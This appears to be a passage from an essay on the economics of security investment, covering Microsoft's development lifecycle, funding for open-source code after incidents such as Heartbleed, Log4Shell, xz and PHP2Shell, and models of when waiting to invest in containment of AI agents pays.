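In early 2004 Microsoft's leaders approved a permanent version of the security push, as Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spreads the work over the whole life of a product. Engineers first take a security course, which they repeat every year, because few of them learned to write secure software at university. As Lipner and Howard describe it, the process then has six stages:

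1. Requirements. The product team gets an adviser from a central security group, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", and they agree on what the product has to achieve before release.
2. Design. The team lists everything in the program that an outsider could reach, and turns off by default whatever most people won't use. It then carries out threat modelling. For each component, it asks what an attacker would want, how they might get it and what would stop them.
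3. Implementation. Programmers follow rules that exclude common dangerous mistakes. Some tools scan the code for errors, while others feed the program malformed data to see if it breaks. Colleagues also read the code, since the tools miss things.
4. Verification. While customers try out a test version, the team holds a security push on the finished code.
5. Release. Two to six months before the product is complete, the central group conducts a Final Security Review. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to go back to the stage that should have caught them, and not simply repair the ones on the list.
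6. Support. After release, Microsoft fixes the flaws that people report, works out why the process missed them, and changes the training or the tools accordingly.

The central group considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. It had less faith in penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the finished product. If they find many flaws, the earlier stages have failed.

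The requirement to turn off unneeded features assumes that some flaws will always get through, much as agent containment assumes that a model's training will sometimes fail.

The SDL became mandatory for software that handles personal information, connects to a network or is meant for use in an organisation. Howard said in an interview for *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) that this covered about 90% of Microsoft's products. The exceptions included games for very young children.

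### Counting security bulletins

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw. Lipner and Howard compared the number of serious bulletins for two server versions of Windows in the year after each release. According to Naraine, Windows 2000, which predated the new methods, had 62, and Windows Server 2003, which was built using most of them, had 24. The new version of IIS had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

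Microsoft's other counts don't fit these very well. In 2004 Microsoft reported 40 serious bulletins for Windows 2000 and 9 for Windows Server 2003 in the first 320 days after each product's release. For both sets of figures to be right, Microsoft would have had to issue another 22 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 15 for Windows Server 2003 in the remaining 45 days of each product's first year. That is hard to believe, because it issued 45 bulletins for all its products in 2004. Perhaps the larger figures are counts of individual flaws, several of which can share a bulletin. Howard later said in an interview for Microsoft's press site that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer serious "vulnerabilities" (Microsoft, 2005). All of these counts show a large improvement, but its exact size is doubtful.

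Microsoft also rated the severity of flaws in its own products. Its four-level rating scale did not exist when it released Windows 2000, so its staff later rated the old bulletins by the new rules. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) said there was "no trickery" in this. However, a comparison of Windows and Linux in The Register called Microsoft's standards "subjective and flawed". It rated half of a set of Windows Server 2003 flaws as critical, while Microsoft rated 38% of them as critical.

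Even an impartial count of bulletins would have been an incomplete measure of security. Bulletins cover only the flaws that people find, and people look hardest at widely used software. Windows Server 2003 had few users in its first year, and attackers had plenty of older machines to choose from. Some improvement had also begun before the Gates memo. Microsoft issued 100 bulletins for all its products in 2000 but only 60 in 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches, 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002). The total rose to 72 in 2002, the year of the push, then fell to 51 and 45 in the next two years. A count also gives all serious flaws equal weight, although Slammer and Blaster each did most of their damage through a single flaw.

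Lipner and Howard also looked at SQL Server before and after its own security push. This is a somewhat better test because the same product was in use throughout, but the easiest flaws tend to be found first, so later counts might have fallen anyway. They call it "premature" to make conclusive claims for the SDL, but a few pages later they write that experience "demonstrates" that the SDL is passing its ultimate test. The first statement fits the evidence better.

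### Whether the worms caused the change

Microsoft started its Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000, more than a year before the Code Red worm, according to an interview with Lipner in DevX. The initiative's team later ran the Windows Server 2003 push and became the central group that conducts the final reviews. But Microsoft did not stop work on Windows for weeks at a time until 2002. The worms seem to have given an existing team the authority to do what it already wanted, which is roughly how Kingdon thought crises affect governments.

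The effects of the worms and of customer pressure are difficult to separate, because the worms hurt Microsoft mostly through its customers. Microsoft did not pay for other people's lost working hours, and if every customer had cleaned up without complaint, it might have gone on publishing fixes every week. Gartner's advice turned some of the customers' losses into a threat to Microsoft's sales. The threat was believable because customers could switch to Apache, whereas Equifax's victims had no alternative.

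How much business Microsoft lost is less clear, and the company may have been reacting more to a fear of losing customers than to actual losses. Lipner and Howard list "market forces" among the reasons for software companies to care about security, and say that the benefits of the SDL, such as fewer fixes and more satisfied customers, outweigh its costs. They had an interest in saying so, but Microsoft did keep paying for the SDL.

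The later steps have slightly different explanations. Blaster probably did a lot to get the firewall turned on, since it showed what happened to computers without one. Lipner and Howard credit the decision to make the SDL mandatory to the good results of the first pushes. By then, the programme had grown from an emergency response into one with its own staff and evidence.

Microsoft could do all this without a law because the people who wanted the change controlled the code, the default settings and the release dates. Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, gave the order, and in Microsoft's *How Do They Do It?* Howard credits the SDL's success to executive support and education. Microsoft did not have to persuade competitors or consult 300,000 organisations, as CISA has had to do over incident reporting.

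The order applied only to Microsoft. Other companies could copy the SDL, and a fair number eventually did something similar. Poll cites a 2009 comparison of software security programmes at nine large organisations and a 2023 survey that found 28 published methods. The US government's recommended practices draw on 25 earlier documents, including the SDL. Legislation took far longer. An American plan for software liability dates from 2023, and the European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, more than twenty years after Code Red.

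### The 2023 breach and the Secure Future Initiative

In 2023, Chinese hackers stole US officials' email from Exchange Online, a service that Microsoft runs on its own computers. In its April 2024 report on the theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized" security investment and careful risk management, as quoted by TechRepublic. Trustworthy Computing was meant to end more or less the same habits.

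Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft's business had changed. The SDL was designed for software that customers installed on their own machines. It offers much less guidance on running a service for millions of people, where security also depends on who holds which keys and whether anyone has closed old accounts. Poll notes that cloud services and automated methods of building software have multiplied the credentials that can leak. This can't be the whole explanation, because the board criticised the company's priorities as well as its procedures, and executives' priorities can shift even while a process stays mandatory for twenty years.

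Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the theft but before the board's report. The management changes came after the report. In May 2024, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security milestones and promised weekly reviews by its leaders and quarterly reviews by its directors, according to CIO Dive. By September, it had appointed 13 deputy security chiefs, each responsible for particular products, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

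Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the effort was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that description because Microsoft kept working on its main products this time, whereas in 2002 it stopped. Thurrott still thinks the company is sincere about improving.

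Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which has the latest figures, reports that by July 2026 sign-in checks that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) covered 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices. It also reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and ended public access to more than 732,000 resources. These measures address the right kind of weakness, since forgotten applications and unnecessary access give intruders a way in. But the figures are Microsoft's own, and they don't show how many attacks the new defences have stopped. The 2005 bulletin counts had faults, but they included flaws that outsiders had found.

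Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report, in November 2025, had 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, so if that number hasn't changed, the other ten are further behind.

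## How incidents brought money to shared open-source code

Microsoft could stop work on Windows because it owned Windows, but much of the software that other programs depend on has no such owner. It is open source, meaning anyone may read, copy, change and use the code for free, and a handful of volunteers often maintain it. AI agents rely on it too. For example, Claude Code builds its sandbox on Linux with bubblewrap, an open-source program.

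Suppose keeping a piece of shared code safe costs $500,000 a year, and each of the 10,000 companies using it would otherwise lose $1,000 a year. Together they would save $10 million, twenty times the cost. But no single company will spend $500,000 to save $1,000, and each is better off if the others pay. A commercial supplier solves this problem by charging every customer. Open-source projects usually don't bill their users, and few companies budget for voluntary payments.

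A serious incident makes the users' losses visible at the same time. It also gives someone a reason to call the largest users in the same week and ask for money, when each can see which rivals have agreed to pay.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts the connections between websites and their visitors. On 7 April 2014 its developers announced a two-year-old flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, that exposed passwords and encryption keys on roughly half a million websites. Thieves used it to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency, and a security company blamed it for the theft of 4.5 million American hospital patients' records. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost.

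The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to a post by Steve Marquess, its self-described "money guy", reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014). It earned much more from support contracts and consulting, though never over $1 million a year. Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* puts the foundation's income in the year before Heartbleed at about €700,000. But consulting customers usually want a new feature or help with a problem, and hardly anyone was paying to have old code reviewed.

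Four programmers maintained OpenSSL, and only one of them did it full-time, according to Techdirt's *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy*. Marquess thought the project needed half a dozen full-time staff. The first response to Heartbleed was about 200 donations. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* put the early total at $9,000, mostly from individuals, an average of about $45 a donation.

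The companies took slightly longer. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and other shared software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies pledged $300,000 each over three years, $3.9 million in all, and more joined later. The initiative had to spread this money over several neglected projects, including the software that synchronizes computers' clocks, although an article carried by LXer said the money was for OpenSSL.

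OpenSSL's share paid for two full-time people for three years and a security audit, according to OpenSSL (2023). In mid-2014 the project published a list of its own faults, including a backlog of unanswered bug reports and no proper system for reviewing changes, and started work on them. The developers knew from the start that the money was "a short-term interim measure". They later tried selling specific features to sponsors, which helped but never produced a reliable income. In 2023, nine years after Heartbleed, their sponsorship still varied from year to year.

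The initiative also missed some obvious candidates at first. In early 2015, Werner Koch, who maintained the code behind most of the popular email encryption programs, was running out of money. One of those programs, Enigmail, got about $1,000 a year in donations. The initiative gave Koch $60,000, and after a news article described the situation, Facebook and the payments company Stripe each promised $50,000 a year. This support came without an attack on the software, although Heartbleed had presumably made donors more willing to help.

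### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that records what a program does. A small group of volunteers maintained it under the Apache Software Foundation, and companies had built it into a huge number of products, often without knowing. In December 2021 a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It let strangers take over computers running Log4j. Hackers backed by Iran used the flaw to enter a US federal agency's network. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to it.

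This time an organisation already existed to take up the problem. The Linux Foundation had started the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in 2020, and it had absorbed the Core Infrastructure Initiative. On 13 January 2022 the White House called the big technology companies and the open-source foundations to a meeting. In May, White House officials attended a second meeting in Washington, where OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. The plan included training for programmers, a team to help projects in an emergency, and yearly outside reviews of up to 200 of the most important components.

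Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged just over $30 million, about a fifth of the roughly $150 million cost. There is no sign that the other $120 million ever arrived. Even the $30 million is hard to trace, because companies helped partly by assigning their own staff. Google, for instance, created a team of engineers to work on open-source projects. The White House could bring executives to a meeting, but it had no power to make their companies pay.

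The most durable result was probably Alpha-Omega, a project smaller than the plan. Microsoft and Google had put $5 million into it in February 2022, a few weeks after the first White House meeting. It pays for security staff at important open-source projects and for automated searches of many smaller ones. Its grants are modest, but it was still making them in 2026, when one paid for people who helped with the PHP emergency described below.

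### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz, a free data-compression program included in nearly every Linux system, exploited the shortage of maintainers. Lasse Collin maintained xz unpaid, and in 2022 told users that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited the time available for it. Accounts that nobody has linked to real people were complaining that Collin was too slow and should share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending in useful work for months, and Collin gradually gave them the authority to publish new versions.

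In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, which gave hidden access to anyone with the right key. The name was almost certainly false, and many experts suspect a government was behind it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on a free database, found the backdoor by chance while measuring the database's performance. Freund noticed that remote logins to a test machine used too much computing power and took about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoored versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems. They had not reached the stable editions that most servers run, but within a few months they might have been on millions of machines.

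The xz incident was a near miss and an unusually clear warning, but it led to much less funding. No group of companies announced a fund on the scale of those of 2014 or 2022. In October 2024 a group of firms started the Open Source Pledge, which asks members to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Its founders mentioned xz and Log4j among their reasons. GitHub and partners set up a $1.25 million security fund the next month. Both efforts addressed a problem people had complained about since Heartbleed, so it is hard to say how much xz contributed to them.

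The simplest explanation is that there were no victims. No company had spent 33,000 hours cleaning up, so no chief executive was asking how to avoid doing it again. Many people also blamed underfunding, but others could reasonably blame a skilled spy, and giving volunteers more money would not obviously stop spies. A donation alone would not have solved Collin's problem either. Collin needed help from somebody trustworthy, and Jia Tan had seemed to be offering that for free.

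| Incident | Harm done | Money pledged | Money delivered | What remained three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (2014) | Thefts of personal data; repairs at about half a million websites | $3.9 million at launch | At OpenSSL, two salaries for three years and an audit | The initiative survived, but OpenSSL's funded posts were ending |
| Log4Shell (2021) | Break-ins; 33,000 hours of work at one US department | Just over $30 million towards a plan of about $150 million | $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, plus companies' own staff; no sign of the full sum | OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, which was still making grants |
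| xz (2024) | None known | No comparable pledge | Small general funds, only loosely connected to xz | Three years will have passed in March 2027 |

Although three cases can't establish a rule, the one incident without victims raised the least money. The sums don't follow the harm very closely, however. Log4Shell raised far larger pledges than Heartbleed partly because they could be collected through an organisation and at a White House meeting.

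### PHP2Shell

About 70% of the websites whose server software is known run on PHP, a programming language that nobody owns. The nonprofit PHP Foundation supports its development with one full-time employee, 14 mostly part-time contractors and an unpaid board, according to the foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, in The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

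The foundation received $730,534 in 2025. Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move its federal websites onto a system written in PHP, according to Bergmann (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP*. The two figures illustrate free-riding fairly well, though Bergmann declines to argue from them that PHP deserves better treatment.

In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds shared software, paid for the first outside audit of PHP's core in more than ten years. The auditors found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While fixing one of them, a developer working for the foundation noticed signs of a more serious flaw. The security team could imagine an attack but couldn't construct one, and other flaws looked more urgent.

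The repair then stalled for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other work to do. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's lack of resources and the way it made decisions, which more money would not have helped.

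In May 2026 the foundation set up a second security team with an Alpha-Omega grant, and in September it used the same grant to add a developer for a short period (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). It also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had first offered to defenders through Project Glasswing. An OpenAI programme then brought in Calif, a security company, which began an audit using AI models on 30 July. On 11 August, Calif and OpenAI independently reported the cause of the 2024 problem, and Calif showed that attackers could use it to take over a server. The foundation immediately made the repair its top priority.

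So early funding paid for the work that found the problem two years before the emergency, but the repair became urgent only after someone demonstrated an attack. The foundation says it could not have put several people on the work full-time without its funding. AI also added to the workload. From the start of July to mid-October, the security team published 15 genuine flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, and Barron said the number of contributors hadn't doubled.

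The team planned to release fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, on 22 October, but moved the release to the 21st after word leaked on the 20th, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). German public bodies took down sites including a state government's main website and the police pages for reporting crimes. *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick* (Knebel, 2026) compares the German state in its title to a passenger travelling without a ticket. Knebel argues that an organisation without a list of the components in its software can do little in such a case except shut its systems down.

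*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that attackers had made millions of attempts in the first day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. By 26 October, attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation. On that evidence, PHP2Shell was a disruptive near miss. Exploitation may have spread later, since Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the flaws in November as "widely exploited".

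The fixes were also incomplete. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from the October repair. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that funders should pay for repairs, testing and maintenance as well as audits, and PHP's experience supports this. Audits appeal to donors because each costs a known amount and ends with a report, but someone then has to spend months working on what it found. The repairs also have to reach users, and *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) reports that a single volunteer manages most of PHP's distribution.

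The foundation had already appealed to businesses for money on 14 October, a week before the emergency, in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Afterwards Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, urged corporations to contribute both money and people.

The early response was small. By 23 October, the largest new gifts listed on the foundation's donation page, Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, were $50,000 from Chainguard, a software security company, and $12,000 from an individual. The page dates them only to October, so either may have come before the flaws became public. Chainguard's gift is also awkward because the foundation accuses the company of breaking the agreement to keep the flaws secret until the release (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

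Most of the foundation's larger donors were giving long before the emergency. Automattic, the company behind the website service WordPress.com, has given $762,500 since 2021, and JetBrains, which sells tools to PHP programmers, has given $476,670. Both would lose business if PHP declined, so they have reason to pay for its upkeep even if others use it without paying. A hospital or bank with a PHP website has much less reason to pay.

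On 25 November, five weeks after the release, the foundation's supporters were still making the case for donations in PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*. No pledge on the scale of 2014 seems to have appeared by then. The most likely source of lasting money may be a European version of the German agency's fund. The European version was still a pilot in November, when the Sovereign Tech Agency was asking developers in its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* which projects mattered most. The agency doesn't present the fund in the survey as a response to PHP2Shell, and it has been paying for this kind of work since 2022.

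## When waiting for an attack pays, and when it does not

Most companies that rely on PHP paid nothing towards its security before October 2026. Free-riding explains part of that, but even a company that owned all its own software would have a reason to wait. If it spends on security before an attack, it may choose the wrong defences, whereas if it waits, it can see where the attacks come from and how much they cost.

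### A two-year example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to contain its AI agents over the next two years. Containment costs $2 million a year and prevents all losses from the agents. Without it, the company will lose either $6 million a year or $0.5 million a year. The company puts the chance of the higher loss at 30%, and it would learn which figure is right after one year without containment.

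The expected loss is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.5, or $2.15 million a year, slightly more than the $2 million cost of containment. Containing the agents for both years is therefore worth 2 × 0.15, or $0.3 million, compared with never containing them. If the company waits a year and then pays for containment only if the losses were high, the plan is worth 0.3 × (6 − 2), or $1.2 million. Waiting is worth four times as much, even though it carries a 30% chance of losing $6 million in the first year, because in the other 70% of cases the company avoids spending $2 million a year to prevent a loss of $0.5 million.

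Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland made this argument about security spending in 2003. They borrowed the idea of a real option, which is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) returns to their original example, an invented company with a security budget of $2.5 million. The company has already committed $1.5 million to the basics, and its managers may do well to hold back some or all of the remaining $1 million until they learn from a breach what threats they face. The option to wait is worth more when the investment's benefit is more uncertain and the money is harder to recover. If a company could resell its defences for what it paid, it would have no reason to delay a purchase that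 looked worthwhile.

The example above also assumes that the company has to commit for both years, which makes containing now worth only $0.3 million. If it could contain its agents for one year, learn as much as by waiting, and then stop if the risk turned out to be low, containing now would be worth 0.15 + 1.2, or $1.35 million, which is more than waiting is worth. That is fairly realistic for some kinds of containment. A company can remove a network rule in an afternoon, and a log of what the rule blocked would give it some idea of what it would have lost without the rule. Moving every agent into its own virtual machine is harder to undo. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for the layers that are easiest to remove, which are often also the cheapest to try.

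Companies tend to spend more on security after a breach. When the retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, it brought forward a plan to spend about $100 million on more secure payment cards and card readers. Gordon and colleagues found the same pattern in their other case studies, and regard it as consistent with a wait-and-see approach. Elsewhere in the same report, they treat it as evidence that companies spend too little even for their own good. The pattern doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a company that waited for good reasons and one that never thought about security would both spend more after a breach.

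A company can also learn from other companies' breaches. Gordon and colleagues argue that sharing information would reduce uncertainty and so encourage companies to invest sooner. Cai and Zhao (2023) dispute this in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity*. In their model, companies are less likely to delay if the shared information suggests that the investment would bring a large benefit, and more likely to delay if it suggests a small one. This seems right, since a company has reason to wait if it learns that others are losing very little.

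### Guessing the weakest link

In the two-year example, the company knows what to buy and is unsure only about whether to buy it. Often, though, a company doesn't know which of its many weaknesses an attacker will use. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this problem with a model they call the iterated weakest link.

In the model, a defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what every defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest unblocked attack, and carries it out if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. In one version of the game, the defender has to choose all the defences at the start, while in the other, the defender can add more after seeing what the attacker does.

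| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if all must be chosen at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, a defender who must choose every defence in advance and one who can respond later both build the same 11 defences, because there is nothing to learn. At an uncertainty of 1, the defender who must choose in advance builds an extra defence to be safe. The one who can respond later starts with nine and suffers more attacks, but earns a return of about 53% on the money spent, compared with 31% for the other.

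When a defender has very little idea where the attack will come from, being able to wait makes them spend more. With only one chance to build defences, they build none, and the attacker succeeds in every round. If they can add defences later, a few are worth building at the start because the attacker will reveal where the next ones should go. Cai and Zhao report a similar effect in companies, which invest less immediately when they can defer but avoid investing nothing.

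Böhme and Moore give British bank cards as an example. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, they correctly expected less fraud in shops. They did not foresee how quickly criminals would start using cloned cards at foreign cash machines, or how much fraud would move to purchases made without the card present. Many banks later introduced devices that check PINs for online payments. They could perhaps have bought the devices at the start, but they would have been guessing where fraud would move.

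A high initial cost does not always favour delay. In the model, a moderately uncertain defender builds more defences in advance when they require a large initial payment. This does not fit well with the real-options argument of Gordon and colleagues, in which money that can't be recovered is a reason to wait.

Whether waiting pays depends heavily on the size of the loss. If each attack costs $25,000, the defender would have to suffer 40 of them to lose the value of the asset. An attack in every third round is then a nuisance, and the defender learns something from each one.

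### Learning over many attacks

In both of these models, the defender starts with some estimate of the risks. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked how well a defender could do without one. The attacker in their model knows the defender's full strategy and may behave irrationally. The defender starts with no list of weaknesses and learns about each one only when the attacker exploits it.

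The model represents a computer system as a map of routes, for example from the internet to a web server and from there to a database. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes. Spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack, but never closes it completely. After each attack, the defender sees which route the attacker took and moves some money there from routes that nobody has attacked.

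Barth and colleagues compare this defender with a planner who knows the whole map from the start but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. They prove that the attacker's average profit against the learner approaches the average profit against the best such plan. In the simplest case, with n routes that are equally easy to defend, the difference per attack after T attacks is at most:

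B × √(ln n ÷ 2T) + B × (ln n + 1) ÷ T

With 100 routes, this is about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might do much better. But the guarantee is impressive only for a defender who can survive a great many attacks.

The learner can also beat a planner who misunderstands the attacker. Suppose a company has 20 servers that look equally important, but only one holds anything an attacker wants. A planner who can't tell them apart has to spread the budget evenly, so the valuable server gets a twentieth of it. The learner sees which server is attacked and moves the money there. The learner also wastes no money defending against attacks that never happen, which is a common problem in security spending.

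The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget without penalty. Barth and colleagues have in mind a business that can survive thefts of credit card numbers and a security chief who can reassign staff. The defender must also be able to see the attacks. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about ten months, so their victims could learn nothing from them during that time. The budget is also not always easy to move. The lesson of the Morris worm came too late to change the early internet's standards easily.

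Barth and colleagues themselves advise against relying on reaction where an attack could be catastrophic, because the defender would have no "next round" in which to use what it had learned.

### The hospital study

Some evidence on whether waiting works comes from Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, which compared what American healthcare organisations spent on security before a failure with what they spent in response to one. The sector suited the question because the law required hospitals to disclose breaches and detailed records of their security purchases existed. The sample covered 2,386 organisations, with data from 2005 to 2009, according to the university course notes *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

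Kwon and Johnson found that security investments made in advance were associated with lower failure rates than those made after a breach. They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how different factors affect the rate of security failures. After accounting for the costs of breaches and security programmes, they also found that the early investments were better value. Johnson (2013) concluded in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals should stop "chasing the past".

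This does not refute the models. The study found an association, and the two groups of hospitals probably differed in other ways. Those that invested early may have been better run, while those that invested only after a breach were probably easier to attack. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) add that some organisations adopt security measures symbolically, and that this affects how much they benefit. A list of purchases would not distinguish a hospital that buys a product mainly to satisfy an inspector from one that uses it properly.

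The models also predict that spending early is better than waiting when the risks are well understood. In the iterated weakest link model, a defender with no uncertainty has no reason to delay any spending. Hospitals in the 2000s could buy established products and read about each other's breaches, so they may have understood their risks better than a company using AI agents for the first time. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that delay is usually sensible just because it can be.

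### Adding a rare, very large loss

So far no single loss has been large enough to ruin anybody. Return to the company with the two-year decision, and suppose that in the high-risk case there is also a chance, q, in each year of a much larger loss, D, which containment would prevent. Containing now gives two years of protection against it, and waiting gives only one. In millions of dollars, the two plans are now worth:

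- containing now: 0.3 + 0.6qD
- waiting a year: 1.2 + 0.3qD

Containing now is the better choice when qD exceeds $3 million. If q is 1%, D must exceed $300 million, which is 50 times the ordinary yearly loss in the high-risk case. A company could therefore reasonably accept every step of the argument for waiting and still be wrong to wait because of a 1-in-100 event.

The company would also have trouble finding out whether it faces the high risk, because waiting teaches it a lot about frequent losses but very little about rare ones. In the example, ordinary losses reveal whether the company is in the high-risk case, but only by assumption. Suppose instead that the large loss is unrelated to the ordinary ones, and the company thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces the 1% risk and a 70% chance that it doesn't. After a year without a disaster, it should lower the 30% to about 29.8%.

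The company may also not pay for all of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than whoever caused it an externality. When an agent leaks customers' records, for example, the customers spend time and money dealing with the consequences. If the company bears only a tenth of D, containing now is in its own interest only if D is more than $3 billion, which is well into the range of a disaster.

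For losses between $300 million and $3 billion, waiting is best for the company but bad for everyone else. If the loss is $1 billion, the company counts $100 million of it, which makes waiting worth $1.5 million and containing now worth $0.9 million. When the whole loss is counted, waiting is worth $4.2 million and containing now is worth $6.3 million. Waiting therefore saves the company $0.6 million and costs society as a whole $2.1 million.

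A tenth is an invented figure, and the real share for AI agents depends on contracts, insurance and the courts. But some of the loss will fall on others whatever the law says, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $200 million causes a loss of $10 billion, it goes bankrupt and loses only $200 million. With q at 1%, a $200 million loss is too small to make containing now worthwhile for its owners, however large the disaster.

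The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little or no thought to external costs when they decided what to spend on security, unsurprisingly, since their job was to look after their own companies. Böhme and Moore note that their model also counts only the defender's private costs, and that governments may still need to act where it suits a defender to spend too little.

### When everyone is hit at once

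All three models describe a single defender. If attacks on different companies are largely independent, this simplification does little harm, and a breach at one company can even warn the others. But many companies use the same software, and increasingly the same few AI models, so an attack on a shared flaw can hit all of them almost at once. Code Red reached its victims within hours, too fast for most of them to learn from each other.

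Losses that arrive together can also be worse than the same losses spread over a decade. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to another hospital, but not if every hospital in the region uses the same failed system. The specialists who might repair it are then in demand everywhere. A single hospital deciding whether to wait has little reason to consider these effects, because it can reasonably assume that its own decision won't determine whether the whole region fails.

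### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, in a race between rivals, even a terrible risk may have no effect on the decision to go first.

The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Two rivals are each deciding whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I, and the system turns out to be safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize worth V and the follower gets roughly nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

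- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The cost of the disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Leading is better whenever V is more than I ÷ π. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe. Each rival will then prefer to lead if the prize is worth more than about $11 billion, whether the disaster would cost it $500 billion or $5 trillion. With no rival and a possible loss of $500 billion, deployment would be worth the risk only if the prize were worth more than about $67 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

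Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack. In the AGI race, holding back offers no protection because the rival goes ahead anyway.

A warning shot would therefore not slow the race merely by convincing both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. It would have to change what they stand to gain or lose, for example by getting the rivals to share the prize, or by leading a government to impose liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system. That liability would not cancel out, because it would fall only on the leader.

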